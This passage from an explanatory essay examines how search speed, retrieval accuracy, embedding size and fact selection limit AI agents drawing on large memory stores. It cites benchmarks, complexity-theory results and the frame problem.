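| Compressed embeddings, then re-ranking | 90.8% | 1,406 |
| Compressed embeddings, then re-ranking | 99.9% | 121 |

Near-perfect recall is possible at this size, but raising recall from 90.8% to 99.9% cut the number of queries per second by a factor of almost twelve.

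A search that relied on compressed embeddings alone never got above 63.9% recall. Compression saves memory by replacing each embedding with a short code, but different items can end up with nearly the same code. *Towards Enabling Distance-Based Memory Addressing* (2026) found that this problem gets worse as the store grows. On three of four data sets, searches using compressed embeddings levelled off at a much lower recall with a billion items than with a million. A larger store can therefore make search less accurate as well as slower. Re-ranking the best candidates with more precise data recovers most of the lost accuracy but slows the search.

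### Conditional lower bounds

Nobody has proved that every method for similarity search on an ordinary computer must be slow, so a better method might still avoid these trade-offs. But researchers have proved conditional lower bounds, which show that if some other problem has no fast algorithm, then similarity search has none either.

One such problem is orthogonal vectors. Suppose a caterer has n dishes and n guests. She gives each dish a row of 0s and 1s showing which allergens it contains, and each guest a row showing which allergens they must avoid. The problem is to determine whether at least one guest can safely eat at least one dish, meaning that their rows have no 1 in the same position. Checking every pair takes n² comparisons. With d allergens, known methods can finish in about n + 2^d steps, which is fast if d is small. The orthogonal vectors conjecture is that no algorithm is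 much faster than checking every pair once d is a large enough multiple of log n. More exactly, for every ε above zero there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n^(2-ε) steps when d = c log n.

A fast exact search would disprove the conjecture. The caterer could pad the rows, without creating new clashes, so that all dishes have the same number of 1s, and likewise all guests. If she then swapped the 0s and 1s in the guests' rows, the safe pairs would be the closest pairs. She could index the dishes and look up the nearest one for each guest.

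For years, the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) gave researchers a further reason to believe the conjecture. SETH concerns k-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses with at most k variables each. It states that for every ε above zero there is a k such that k-SAT takes at least 2^((1-ε)n) steps, so when k is large, no algorithm is much faster than trying all 2^n settings.

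To connect the two problems, we split the variables into two halves, each with N = 2^(n/2) possible settings. For each setting, we write a row with one entry per clause, with a 1 wherever the setting fails to satisfy the clause by itself. Two settings, one from each half, together satisfy every clause exactly when their rows have no 1 in the same position. An algorithm that found such a pair in N^1.9 steps would therefore solve SAT in 2^(0.95n) steps, which SETH rules out.

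Rubinstein (2018), in *Hardness of Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search*, extended this reasoning to almost exact searches. Suppose a program must answer queries slightly faster than a full scan, for example in time N^0.99, and may spend up to some fixed power of N preparing its index. If SETH holds, there is some ε for which no such index can guarantee an answer within a factor of 1 + ε of the nearest distance.

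Rubinstein's proof concerns a batch problem, finding the closest pair between two lists. *Distributed PCP Theorems for Hardness of Approximation in P* (2017) explains why the bound also applies to single queries. Suppose an index of N items took N³ steps to build and answered each query in N^0.9 steps. A program could cut one list into buckets of N^(1/6) items and build a small index for each, which takes N^(4/3) steps in total. It could then look up every item from the other list in every bucket, which takes about N^1.98 steps. That would solve the batch problem faster than the N² bound allows, so an index cannot avoid the bound by taking longer to build.

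### Why worst cases need not be typical

Rubinstein's bound applies only to very small ε, and SETH alone gives no way to calculate how small. An agent can probably tolerate a much looser approximation. Rubinstein notes that a known algorithm solves the batch problem to within a factor of two in about N^(8/7) steps. That averages N^(1/7) steps per query, or about 19 for a billion items.

The bound also covers the hardest possible inputs, such as rows that encode a logic puzzle, which an agent's notes are unlikely to resemble. For an average-case version of the batch problem, Rubinstein cites algorithms that take about N^1.6 steps however small ε is. Their speed depends on the exponent for matrix multiplication, which improved to 9/4 in 2026. With that exponent, the formula Rubinstein gives for the faster algorithm yields N^1.5.

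*On Worst-Case Guarantees for Graph-Based Nearest-Neighbor Search* (2026) proves, without relying on any unproved assumption, that there is a set of points on which every graph index, including HNSW, takes time proportional to N. The search visits these points in the same order whatever the query is, so the distances it measures don't help guide it. But the construction uses as many dimensions as there are items, so a store of a billion notes would need embeddings a billion numbers long.

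### How the results of late 2026 changed the assumptions

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the discovery to an internal Claude model. OpenAI's algorithm, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow summarises in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), solves k-SAT for every fixed k in about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, ignoring constant factors in the exponent. As n increases, this falls below 2^(cn) for every positive c.

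Rubinstein's deduction is still valid, but its premise, SETH, is false, so the deduction no longer rules out fast near-exact search. Fortnow points out that the consequences of SETH could still be true for other reasons. One of them, the orthogonal vectors conjecture, remains open, according to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026). A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would give a fast algorithm for SAT, but the reverse does not follow. Rubinstein's argument can start from the orthogonal vectors conjecture instead of SETH, and *Finding the Farthest in High Dimensions* (2026) assumes a version of that conjecture directly.

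The conjecture has lost much of its support, though. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (Fischer, 2026) refuted another assumption from which researchers had derived the hardness of orthogonal vectors in moderate dimensions. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine et al., 2026) proposes the Satisfiability Hypothesis as a replacement for many other purposes, but that hypothesis is too weak to help here. It rules out only SAT algorithms that take 2^(n^(1-ε)) steps, and even a very fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would yield only a 2^(n/2) algorithm for SAT, which the hypothesis allows. The paper also notes that a version of SETH with no limit on clause length is still open. The halving argument works for that version too, which could therefore still support the hardness of exact search on long rows.

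Chukhin proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that circuits with a fixed number of layers need almost n² gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the row length is a large enough power of log n. This is some evidence against a faster program, but one remains possible because such circuits are much weaker than ordinary computers.

None of this has changed the speed of any search engine. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that the new SAT algorithm will never beat the standard method in practice. The effect on whether retrieval costs limit capability is modest, because the theoretical reason to expect slow near-exact search has only become weaker, and it applied only to worst cases.

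### How physical distance limits access

Counting steps leaves out how long each step takes. Items occupy space, and a signal has to travel to them. The number of items that fit in a ball of radius r grows as r³, so the distance to the farthest of N items grows as the cube root of N. On a flat chip, it grows as the square root of N. Even a hash table lookup therefore cannot stay constant in time as the store grows, because the farthest addresses get farther away.

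Suppose each item occupies a cube a tenth of a millimetre on a side. A billion items then fill a cube 10 centimetres across, which light crosses in a third of a nanosecond. Laid out flat, they cover a square about 3 metres across, which light crosses in about 10 nanoseconds. A solid-state drive takes roughly a tenth of a millisecond to fetch an item. A cubic store would have to be 30 kilometres across, and hold more than 10^25 items, for light to take that long to cross it.

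Putting the most used items closest reduces the average delay. In the earlier model of demand, the chance of needing the i-th most used fact is proportional to i^-1.5. If the facts are packed outwards from the centre, with the most used first, the average distance to a needed fact levels off at about 2.5 times the distance to the first fact, however large the store becomes. On a flat chip, the average distance grows only as log N.

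Computers use the same principle, keeping a little data in fast memory beside the processor, more in main memory and most on drives. The large differences in speed between these levels come mainly from the technology, not from the speed of light. In the existing disk-based systems that Kang and colleagues examined, waiting for the drive took more than 90% of search time.

Fetching more data at once can shorten a search. In one test with DiskANN, reading one item at a time took 184 reads and 24.5 milliseconds per query. Reading four at a time took 196 reads but only 11.3 milliseconds. With eight at a time, the extra reads began to slow the search again.

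Caching, which keeps often-used data in fast memory, helps more if the search adapts to what is cached. Kang and colleagues' program examines candidates already in memory before it decides what to read from the drive. When its memory budget rose from 0.3 to 0.9 times the size of the data, it handled 2.2 times as many queries per second on one data set. Starling, an older system, gained only 16%, because its search followed the same path whether or not the data was already in memory.

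### Signal delay in large brains

Brains face a similar problem with much slower signals. Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* compares a honeybee with an elephant, whose brain is about five million times larger. Signals take more than 100 times as long to cross the elephant's brain, which roughly matches the cube root of the size ratio, 171.

Thickening axons, the fibres that carry signals between neurons, would reduce the delay, but doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and makes its signals only about 40% faster. Large brains instead group neurons with similar functions into densely connected modules and have fewer direct long-distance links. This saves space and energy, but the remaining long links seem to matter a great deal. In one brain-imaging study, people with shorter paths between brain areas tended to have higher IQs, though this correlation does not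 show that shorter paths cause higher IQ.

Tighter packing also helps. Most neurons in the primate cortex stay small as the brain gets larger, whereas rodent neurons grow. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a 45-kilogram brain, compared with 1.4 kilograms for a human. At the same tissue density, that brain would be about three times as wide as a human's.

Signals take longer to cross a larger brain, but knowing more does not necessarily require one, since people learn throughout their lives without their brains growing in proportion. The delay is also short. A signal travelling at 10 metres per second would cross a human brain in about 15 milliseconds, while recalling a fact often takes half a second or more.

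### Which growth rates could matter at realistic sizes

An agent that saved one note every second would take 32 years to accumulate a billion. At the speed Kang and colleagues measured, a hundred searches of that store would take about 1.4 seconds. Even if search time kept growing 3.3-fold with every tenfold increase in store size, one search among a trillion notes would take about half a second. That is fast enough for most tasks, so search time alone is unlikely to put a practical limit on agents that use graph search.

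A full scan could limit the growth of capability. Scanning the billion items in the table takes 100 seconds, and a thousand processors could cut that to a tenth of a second, but the total computation would be the same. If a language model had to read and score each note, at a tenth of a second per note, one model would take about three years to get through a billion notes. An agent can avoid this only if a faster search first narrows the store to a few candidates, and that search may miss the relevant note if its embedding is not close to the query's.

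## Telling the relevant item from similar ones

A fast search can still return the wrong item. A cook looking for her grandmother's lemon cake may get a lemon drizzle loaf because its embedding is closest to the query's. Accuracy depends on how far the relevant item stands out from similar ones, and it may stand out less as the store grows.

### How a search ranks items

To score an item, most embedding searches multiply its list of numbers by the query's, number by number, and add up the results. This sum is the inner product of the two lists. Suppose the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), the lemon cake's is (0.6, 0.8) and a fish pie's is (-0.6, 0.8). The cake scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the pie scores -0.48 + 0.48 = 0. The program returns the k items with the highest scores, known as the top k. Engineers call this method dense retrieval.

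*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system with 1.9 billion passages. An approximate search finds hundreds of candidates, a stronger embedding model re-ranks them, and a language model reads the top three or ten.

The main alternative is keyword search, usually with a formula called BM25, which scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

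### Accuracy when distractors are independent

If each of the N distractors in a store independently has a chance x of outscoring the relevant item, the relevant item ranks first with probability (1 - x)^N, and on average Nx distractors rank above it. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) uses this reasoning to show that wrong results become more likely as a store grows.

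If the scores also follow a normal distribution, we can work out how high the relevant item has to score. The chance that a normal score lies more than t standard deviations above the mean is roughly e^(-t²/2), ignoring a factor that changes more slowly. Among N distractors, about N × e^(-t²/2) score that high. This number falls to one when

t = √(2 ln N).

The best of a thousand distractors therefore lies about 3.7 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a million about 5.3 and the best of a billion about 6.4. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) gives a correction that lowers these figures to about 3.1, 4.8 and 6.0.

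The required score grows very slowly, but an item that falls short of it has little chance. The following table gives the probability that the relevant item comes first:

| Relevant item's score, in standard deviations above the mean | 1,000 distractors | 1 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | about 0 | about 0 |
| 5 | 99.97% | 75% | about 0 |
| 6 | over 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |
| 7 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

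An embedding model that raised the relevant item's similarity score from 5 to 7 standard deviations above the mean would more than make up for a thousandfold increase in the size of the store.

Measured accuracy declines more gradually, because some queries are much harder than others. In *Web Scale on a Budget*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) studied searches for a particular object among up to 100 million distractor images. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in the number of images, without levelling off. The values of x were spread over many powers of ten, so each increase caused more queries to fail. They estimated x from a 5% sample of the distractors and predicted accuracy at full size with an average error of about half a percentage point.

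The normal distribution only approximates how similarity scores are spread. *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) found that the highest scores from a real embedding model become rarer as they approach an upper limit. This limit restricts how high distractors can score, but it also leaves less room for the relevant item to score above them.

### Why similar items do more harm

The calculation assumes that distractors are spread independently, but real stores contain groups of items on the same subject. *Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (2026) models this by giving each distractor a score made up of a part shared by its cluster and a part of its own.

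Suppose the shared part accounts for 90% of the variance in scores. The cook asks about lemon cakes, and the shared part for the lemon cake cluster is 4 standard deviations above average. Scores in the cluster average 3.8 and vary by only about 0.3. If the right recipe scores 4.5, there is a 73% chance that at least one of a hundred other lemon cakes scores higher, but only a 29% chance that any of 100,000 unrelated recipes does.

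The effect of learning more therefore depends on what the agent learns. Going deeper into one subject keeps adding close competitors to the items the agent already knows, while taking up new subjects adds few. Expertise often consists of deep knowledge of one subject.

Embedding models can also make unrelated items look similar. Reimers and Gurevych tested models from 2020 by adding strings of random letters to a store of real passages. With 100 million strings, at least one outranked the right passage for 7% of queries, even with the best model they trained. When they gave the random text real Wikipedia titles and tested another model, the figure was 12%. Keyword search never ranked a random string above the right passage. The embedding models' error rates were far above what the researchers' formula predicted for evenly spread embeddings, because the models used only a small part of the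 available space.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents*, tested the effect of similar memories on AI agents. They built 50 travel-planning scenarios in which a traveller's preference changes and the agent later has to act on it. For each question, the agent retrieved three memories. The researchers used three main measures:

- Plasticity is the share of cases in which the agent adopts a valid, lasting update.
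- Stability is the share in which it keeps an established preference when a newer memory describes only a one-off exception.
- Target Recall@3 is the share in which the memory it needs is among the three it retrieves.

Adding noise had a modest effect. As the store grew from 3 to 135 memories, average plasticity fell unevenly from 0.51 to 0.46, and stability rose unevenly from 0.20 to 0.29. Dense retrieval accounted for the loss in plasticity. Its plasticity score fell from 0.50 to 0.38, while the score for keyword search hardly changed.

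The researchers then added the same number of memories each time but varied how they related to the question. Neutral memories resembled the others in form but had no bearing on the preference. Unrelated ones concerned other people or other attributes. Repeated ones gave further support to the old preference, and conflicting ones gave a different value for the same preference. Plasticity was 0.84 before any additions. With eight added memories, the results were:

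| Added memories | Plasticity, dense | Plasticity, keyword | Target Recall@3, dense | Target Recall@3, keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Repeated | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Conflicting | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.34 |

With dense retrieval, adding eight unrelated memories lowered plasticity by 0.18, while adding eight repeated or conflicting ones lowered it by about 0.45. Repeated memories left stability unchanged, but conflicting ones cut it from 0.92 to 0.54. Three other embedding models also retrieved the right memory much less often after repeated or conflicting memories were added.

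With keyword search and conflicting memories, the agent used the right memory whenever it retrieved it, so the whole loss came from retrieval. With dense retrieval, the agent sometimes retrieved the right memory and still gave the wrong answer.

The test is hard because there are eight rival items for only three places. Which method does worse also depends on the data. When the researchers let outdated versions of a fact pile up in four other datasets, keyword search did far worse than dense retrieval. Its plasticity fell by 0.72 to 0.94, compared with 0.04 to 0.12 for dense retrieval, probably because old and new versions of a fact often share most of their words. Psychologists have long studied similar interference in people.

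Much of the harm is avoidable. Ding and colleagues trained a small program to decide how much weight to give each search method. Compared with training on clean examples alone, adding examples of interference raised the share of correct answers by 11 to 61 percentage points across the five datasets.

### How embedding size limits what a search can return

Many tasks also need several items at once. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that the number of dimensions in an embedding limits which sets of documents can rank highest together, whatever the query.

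A small relevance table helps to explain the idea. A plus means that the recipe is relevant to the query:

| Query | Lemon cake | Almond tart | Banana bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a glaze | + | + | - |
| Contains nuts | - | + | + |
| Keeps for a week | + | - | + |

The sign rank of a table is the smallest number of dimensions in which embeddings can give every plus a positive score and every minus a negative one. One dimension is too few here, because each embedding would be a single number and at least two recipes would have the same sign. No query could then score one of those two above zero and the other below, but for every pair of recipes there is a query to which only one is relevant.

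Two dimensions are enough if the three recipes point in directions 120 degrees apart and each query points directly away from the recipe it should exclude. The two relevant recipes then each score 0.5 and the other scores -1, so the sign rank is 2.

Weller and colleagues based an early version of their argument on sign rank, but it gave only a weak limit, because about 2k dimensions are enough to return every possible set of k documents, however large the store is. However, this solution needs embeddings of unlimited precision, because relevant and irrelevant documents can have almost identical scores.

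Their current theorem therefore requires a gap. For embeddings of length 1, every relevant document must outscore every irrelevant one by at least 2γ. Two queries that call for different sets must then lie at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of such points fit into d dimensions. This gives

d ≥ ln C(N, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from N. With γ = 0.1, the minimum number of dimensions is:

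| Documents to return together | 1 million in the store | 1 billion in the store |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 17 |
| 100 | 425 | 713 |
| 1,000 | 3,296 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings used in research have about 4,096 dimensions. Making the store a thousand times larger less than doubles the number of dimensions needed, while the number of documents that must be retrieved together has a much stronger effect. The theorem also requires every possible set of documents to be retrievable, though an agent would never request most of these sets.

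The researchers next looked for the store size at which embeddings fail in practice. They adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the test, without using any text, and included one query for every possible pair of documents. They added documents until the embeddings failed, which happened at about 10 documents with 4 dimensions, 120 with 20 and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fitted to these results predicts failure at 500,000 documents for 512 dimensions, 4 million for 1,024 and 250 million for 4,096.

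These last figures extrapolate the curve to ninety times the largest number of dimensions tested, so they are very rough. They also reflect the results of only one training method. The paper notes that other researchers solved the same kind of problem in fewer dimensions by training differently and requiring no gap.

### The LIMIT test and the alternatives

Weller and colleagues turned the theory into a dataset called LIMIT. It contains 50,000 short documents describing what people like and 1,000 simple questions, such as who likes apples. Each question has two correct documents. Only 46 documents are correct for any question, and the questions cover nearly every pair of them.

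The table below gives recall, which here means the percentage of correct documents that the search returned. The first three methods use a single embedding per document.

| Method | Top 100 of 50,000 documents | Top 2 of 46 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 18.9 | 54.3 |
| Gemini Embeddings | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3 Embeddings | 4.8 | 19.0 |
| ModernColBERT (many embeddings per document) | 54.8 | 83.5 |
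| BM25 (keywords) | 93.6 | 97.8 |

The theoretical limit cannot be the main reason for these failures. When the researchers adjusted embeddings directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the 46 documents, yet models with thousands of dimensions did badly. Training on similar questions raised recall in the top ten to only 2.8%. However, *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) cites later experiments in which training for the task closed much of the gap between single-embedding models and the alternatives. LIMIT is therefore better evidence of how current models use their dimensions than of a limit they cannot pass.

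BM25, a keyword search method, does well on LIMIT because each question repeats a word from the right documents. When the researchers replaced the items people liked with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score on the 46 documents dropped by 89%, and Qwen3's by 39%.

Multi-vector models such as ModernColBERT keep a separate embedding for each token. They find the best match in the document for each query token, then combine the results. Agarwal and colleagues proved that this can be a large advantage when a query has several conditions and a document can meet each one in several ways, as in a search for shoes that are red or blue, and leather or suede. For a family of such queries with m conditions, a single embedding needs a number of dimensions that grows exponentially with m, while the total size of a set of embeddings need only grow as m^6.

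They also built a shopping test called ANDOR, with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-embedding models before either had trained on the task, and about twice as high afterward. *NeoMME* (2026) points out that multi-vector models need more storage, which grows with the number of tokens. It also cautions that artificial tests like these do not prove that multi-vector search is better for every task.

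A reranker reads the query and a candidate document together, so it does not have to compress the document into a fixed list of numbers beforehand. Weller and colleagues gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 documents and 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly. In a large store, though, a reranker depends on a faster search to find the candidates.

### Larger stores that still improved answers

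Despite these sources of error, language models have given better answers when they had more text to search. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a store of 1.4 trillion tokens from web pages, books, scientific papers and other sources. For each question, a language model read the three highest-ranked passages from the search.

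Scores on two tests of factual recall and on MMLU kept rising as the store grew. With the full store, the model Llama 2 7B scored 77.0% on TriviaQA, up from 64.1% without retrieval, and 49.3% on MMLU, up from 45.8%. Results on medical exam questions were mixed.

The answers in Natural Questions, the other recall test, come from Wikipedia, which makes it a useful check on whether other text distracts the model. The model scored 34.6% both with a store containing only Wikipedia and with the full store, which was more than forty times as large, so the extra text did no measurable harm. Removing duplicates helped scores on this test keep rising as the store grew. A reranker with access to the correct answers did much better than a real one, which means the store contained useful passages that the search ranked too low.

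Careful selection also helps. Lyu and colleagues filtered a large web collection from 894 billion words down to 172 billion, then added books, papers, mathematics and other sources to create CompactDS, a store of 380 billion words. Retrieving from it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 46.9% to 55.9% on the mathematics test MATH. Scoring the candidates exactly after the approximate search accounted for 3 points of the gain on MMLU Pro.

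These gains are compatible with a falling chance of finding any given item, because a larger store is also more likely to contain an answer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BM25 Wins at Scale*, separated the two effects. They used the simulated records of a fictional company and put all the relevant documents, along with a set of misleading ones, into the smallest store. Every document they added after that could only get in the way. The scores combine correctness and completeness:

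| Method | 1,144 documents | 21,614 documents | 511,959 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 74.7 | 64.9 | 50.5 |
| Dense retrieval | 58.1 | 44.2 | 29.9 |
| Agent browsing files | 77.4 | 62.6 | 30.7 |

BM25 lost about nine points on average for each tenfold increase, similar to the steady decline that Meivar and Avidan measured for images. The added documents were related, since they all described the same company, but they were not chosen to mislead. The setting favoured keyword search because the questions contained precise terms and the dense search used a small embedding model. BM25 still beat dense retrieval when the researchers reworded the questions, though they tested this only in small stores.

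The browsing agent failed mostly because it could not find the right files. In the largest store, it found at least one relevant document for only 39% of a sample of 150 questions. Giving the same agent BM25 as a search tool doubled that figure to 78%. Its score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, compared with 54.8 for a single BM25 search, and it used about a ninth as many tokens as before. Rephrasing queries and searching again therefore made up for much of the difficulty, but the agent still scored about 21 points lower than it had in the smallest store.

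## Working out which facts a complex task needs

In most of the searches described so far, the right item resembled the request, but often it doesn't. Suppose a friend tells the cook in March that she is allergic to tree nuts, and in June the cook decides to bake macarons for the friend's birthday. The allergy is the most important thing the cook knows about this task, but a search for "macaron recipe" will not find it. A third fact, that macarons contain almond flour, connects the allergy to the task.

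AI agents make the same mistake. In *Keep It InMind*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) built a test called InMind from 125 tasks of this kind. In each, a user mentions a personal fact partway through a long series of conversations and much later makes a request that the fact should affect. When the researchers put the fact in the context, GPT-5-mini responded correctly to 84.0% of requests. When the agent had to retrieve the fact, no search method got above 16.0%, even though some systems recalled nearly all the same facts when asked for them directly.

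The researchers deliberately made the test hard by discarding the 700 of 1,000 candidate tasks in which the fact too obviously resembled the request. The test measures how badly similarity search can fail, but not how often everyday requests need facts that don't obviously resemble them.

### Relevance depends on the task

The cook learns about the allergy before she knows which tasks it will affect. She could file it under "baking", but it also matters when she buys hand cream that contains almond oil, and it doesn't matter when she bakes plain bread. To label it completely, she would have to list every product that contains nuts, including those she has never heard of.

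*OBLIQ-Bench* (Tchuindjo, Shah and Khattab, 2026) tested how much labelling in advance can achieve. One of its tasks is to search 3,508 mathematics problems for those that can be solved with the same technique as a given problem. The score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant problems appear nearer the top of the first ten results. Searching the problems themselves with one embedding model scored 9.8. The score rose to 13.8 when a language model first described each problem without knowing what anyone would search for. Labels that recorded the right property scored 27.6, but this is an upper bound because the researchers also used those labels to decide which answers were correct.

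A more sweeping argument is that minds are finite, so they have to leave most of what they know out of any decision. This compresses the information in a way that favours some facts over others, and the only way to remove that bias is to adopt another criterion of relevance, which has its own bias. On this view, more information enlarges the selection problem, and the idea of an all-knowing, neutral adviser may be incoherent.

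It is hard to dispute that an agent must exclude some facts, but this doesn't establish a limit on its capability. The agent doesn't need a neutral criterion for excluding facts if it has one that works for the task, and researchers can measure which of two criteria works better. The argument also doesn't include a growth rate, which a practical ceiling depends on.

### The frame problem

Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem. The name comes from a 1969 paper by the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who found that describing an action in formal logic required stating what it leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. If a robot paints a bowl, its program needs a statement that painting doesn't move the bowl, another that it doesn't turn on the oven, and so on. With a hundred actions and a thousand facts, a program could need nearly 100,000 such statements.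 Logicians later found compact ways to state that everything stays the same unless an action changes it, which largely solved this version of the problem.

The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor were more interested in how an agent decides what to think about. In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), Dennett imagined a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. It pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while it is still reasoning, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, and it runs out of time while listing thousands that it should ignore.

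Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) and later work that some mental processes draw on a small and fixed body of information. Working out the grammar of a sentence takes knowledge of the language and little else. Deciding what to believe is different, because anything a person knows may bear on anything else. A fact about plants can count against a theory in astronomy if someone finds a connection. Some judgements, such as which of two explanations is simpler overall, depend on all of a person's beliefs together.

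A computation, however, depends only on the form of the information it processes, and nothing about the form of "she is allergic to tree nuts" marks it as relevant to macarons. A program would therefore have to check everything, which takes too long, or consult a fixed selection, which sometimes leaves out what matters. Fodor concluded that nobody could explain how people do better than this. If every unexamined fact might be decisive, the computation needed to select facts reliably grows at least in proportion to the number of stored facts, N.

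### Replies to Fodor

Most facts that might bear on a decision turn out to be irrelevant, and people don't find all the relevant ones. They consider what comes to mind and stop when it seems sufficient, so they sometimes make mistakes, such as serving macarons, which contain almonds, to a friend with a nut allergy. Simple rules of thumb can produce this behaviour. For example, an agent might try recent and often-used memories first, which fits Anderson and Schooler's account of memory. Fodor objected that choosing the right rule for a situation itself requires judging what is relevant. An agent can avoid that further judgement by choosing its rules by habit, but a habit may not suit a new situation.

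An agent can also learn some of the connections between facts before a task arrives. A cook who has read many allergy warnings thinks of nuts as soon as she sees almond flour on a list of ingredients. Embeddings capture such associations when related things often appear together in text. In the InMind test, all six memory systems retrieved the needed fact more often when the embedding had eight times as many dimensions, but the best still retrieved it for only 12.0% of requests. Li and colleagues suggest that many of the necessary connections, such as those between drugs and foods, link words that seldom appear together in text.

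Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars replied in 2005 that Fodor had assumed a single process examining facts one after another. They proposed instead that many specialised processes run at the same time. Each responds if the situation is relevant to it, and the strongest response enters a workspace that all the processes can read. This would explain how a decisive fact can come to mind quickly without a central search. But this design saves time by using more hardware, and the total work still grows with N.

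### Facts that matter only in combination

Complex tasks make it harder to select facts, because some facts are useful only together. Suppose the cook knows that her friend takes carbamazepine, that grapefruit interacts with this drug, and that the marmalade in her favourite cake contains grapefruit. She has a reason to change the cake only if she considers all three facts together.

A store of N facts contains roughly N^k/k! possible sets of k facts. A thousand facts contain 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 sets of three. Doubling the store multiplies the number of sets of three by about eight. If an agent had to examine every set, even a small store would be unmanageable, and faster hardware would barely help.

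An agent can avoid most of this work if each fact leads to the next. The cook can look up what is in the marmalade, then which drugs grapefruit affects, then whether her friend takes any of them. If she scans all thousand facts for each lookup, she examines 3,000 items in total. If no single fact gives a clue but two together determine what the third must be, the agent can go through the 499,500 pairs and look up the third fact for each. The full count applies only when no part of a set gives any sign of being useful, as with a combination lock that gives no feedback until every digit is right.

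*Beyond RAG for Agent Memory* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes xMemory, a system that builds a set of memories step by step. It repeatedly adds the memory that best combines relevance to the question with new information. Then it adds longer passages only while they reduce the language model's uncertainty about the answer. On questions about long conversations that require several facts, xMemory scored 40.0 with GPT-5 nano, compared with 32.3 for ordinary similarity search. But xMemory starts from a similarity search, and it got at most 6.4% of InMind tasks right.

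Searching in steps also works fairly well with a larger store. *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) tested an agent that searches for words and phrases in the most promising documents first and uses what it finds to choose its next search. The agent answered 84% of 100 difficult questions with a store of 100,000 documents, and 79% after the researchers added 900,000 unrelated ones.

### How small errors add up

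A task may also need many facts that are each easy to find. If an agent finds each of 100 independent facts with 99% probability, it finds all of them only 37% of the time. With 99.9% probability per fact, it finds all of them 90% of the time. To keep the same overall success rate as tasks need more facts, an agent must therefore reduce its error rate per fact proportionally.

This calculation assumes that every fact is essential, that errors are independent and that the agent never notices a miss. If all the errors fell on the same few tasks, the overall success rate could be as high as 99%. If the agent instead notices nine out of ten misses and searches once more for each, with the same 99% chance of success, the failure rate per fact drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and overall success rises from 37% to about 90%.

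But a second search helps only if it returns something different, and an agent can't check for something it doesn't know it has overlooked. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined 175 runs of a search agent and found that repeated searching failed in several ways. In one run, twelve rounds returned 60 results but only 28 different documents, and the agent never reached the two most important parts of the question. In another, the agent used all seven rounds on one half of a two-part question.

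### Searching when similarity is a poor guide

*A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers research on searches in which a chain of reasoning connects the question to the useful document. In one of its examples, the question is whether boiled seawater is safe to drink, and the useful document explains what happens to dissolved salt when water boils.

The best-known test is *BRIGHT*, for which Su, Yen and colleagues collected nearly 1,400 questions from question-and-answer websites, programming exercises and mathematics competitions. An embedding model that scored 59.0 on a standard retrieval test scored 18.3 on BRIGHT.

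Scores have since risen a lot. The following are averages over all of BRIGHT, again measured by nDCG@10:

| Method | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search with the original question | July 2024 | 14.5 |
| Keyword search with GPT-4's reasoning about the question | July 2024 | 27.0 |
| XRR2, then first on the leaderboard | June 2025 | 40.3 |
| INF-X-Retriever | December 2025 | 63.4 |
| AURA | October 2026 | 34.7 |

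INF-X-Retriever uses one model to work out what information a question calls for and another to search for it. *Learning When to Think* (2026) introduces AURA, a single retrieval model that does its own reasoning. AURA's score is therefore more comparable to the 28.9 scored by the best non-reasoning retrieval model in the same study. Reasoning also takes more computation. Wei and colleagues estimate that re-ranking methods use around 10^14 operations and multi-step agents around 10^16.

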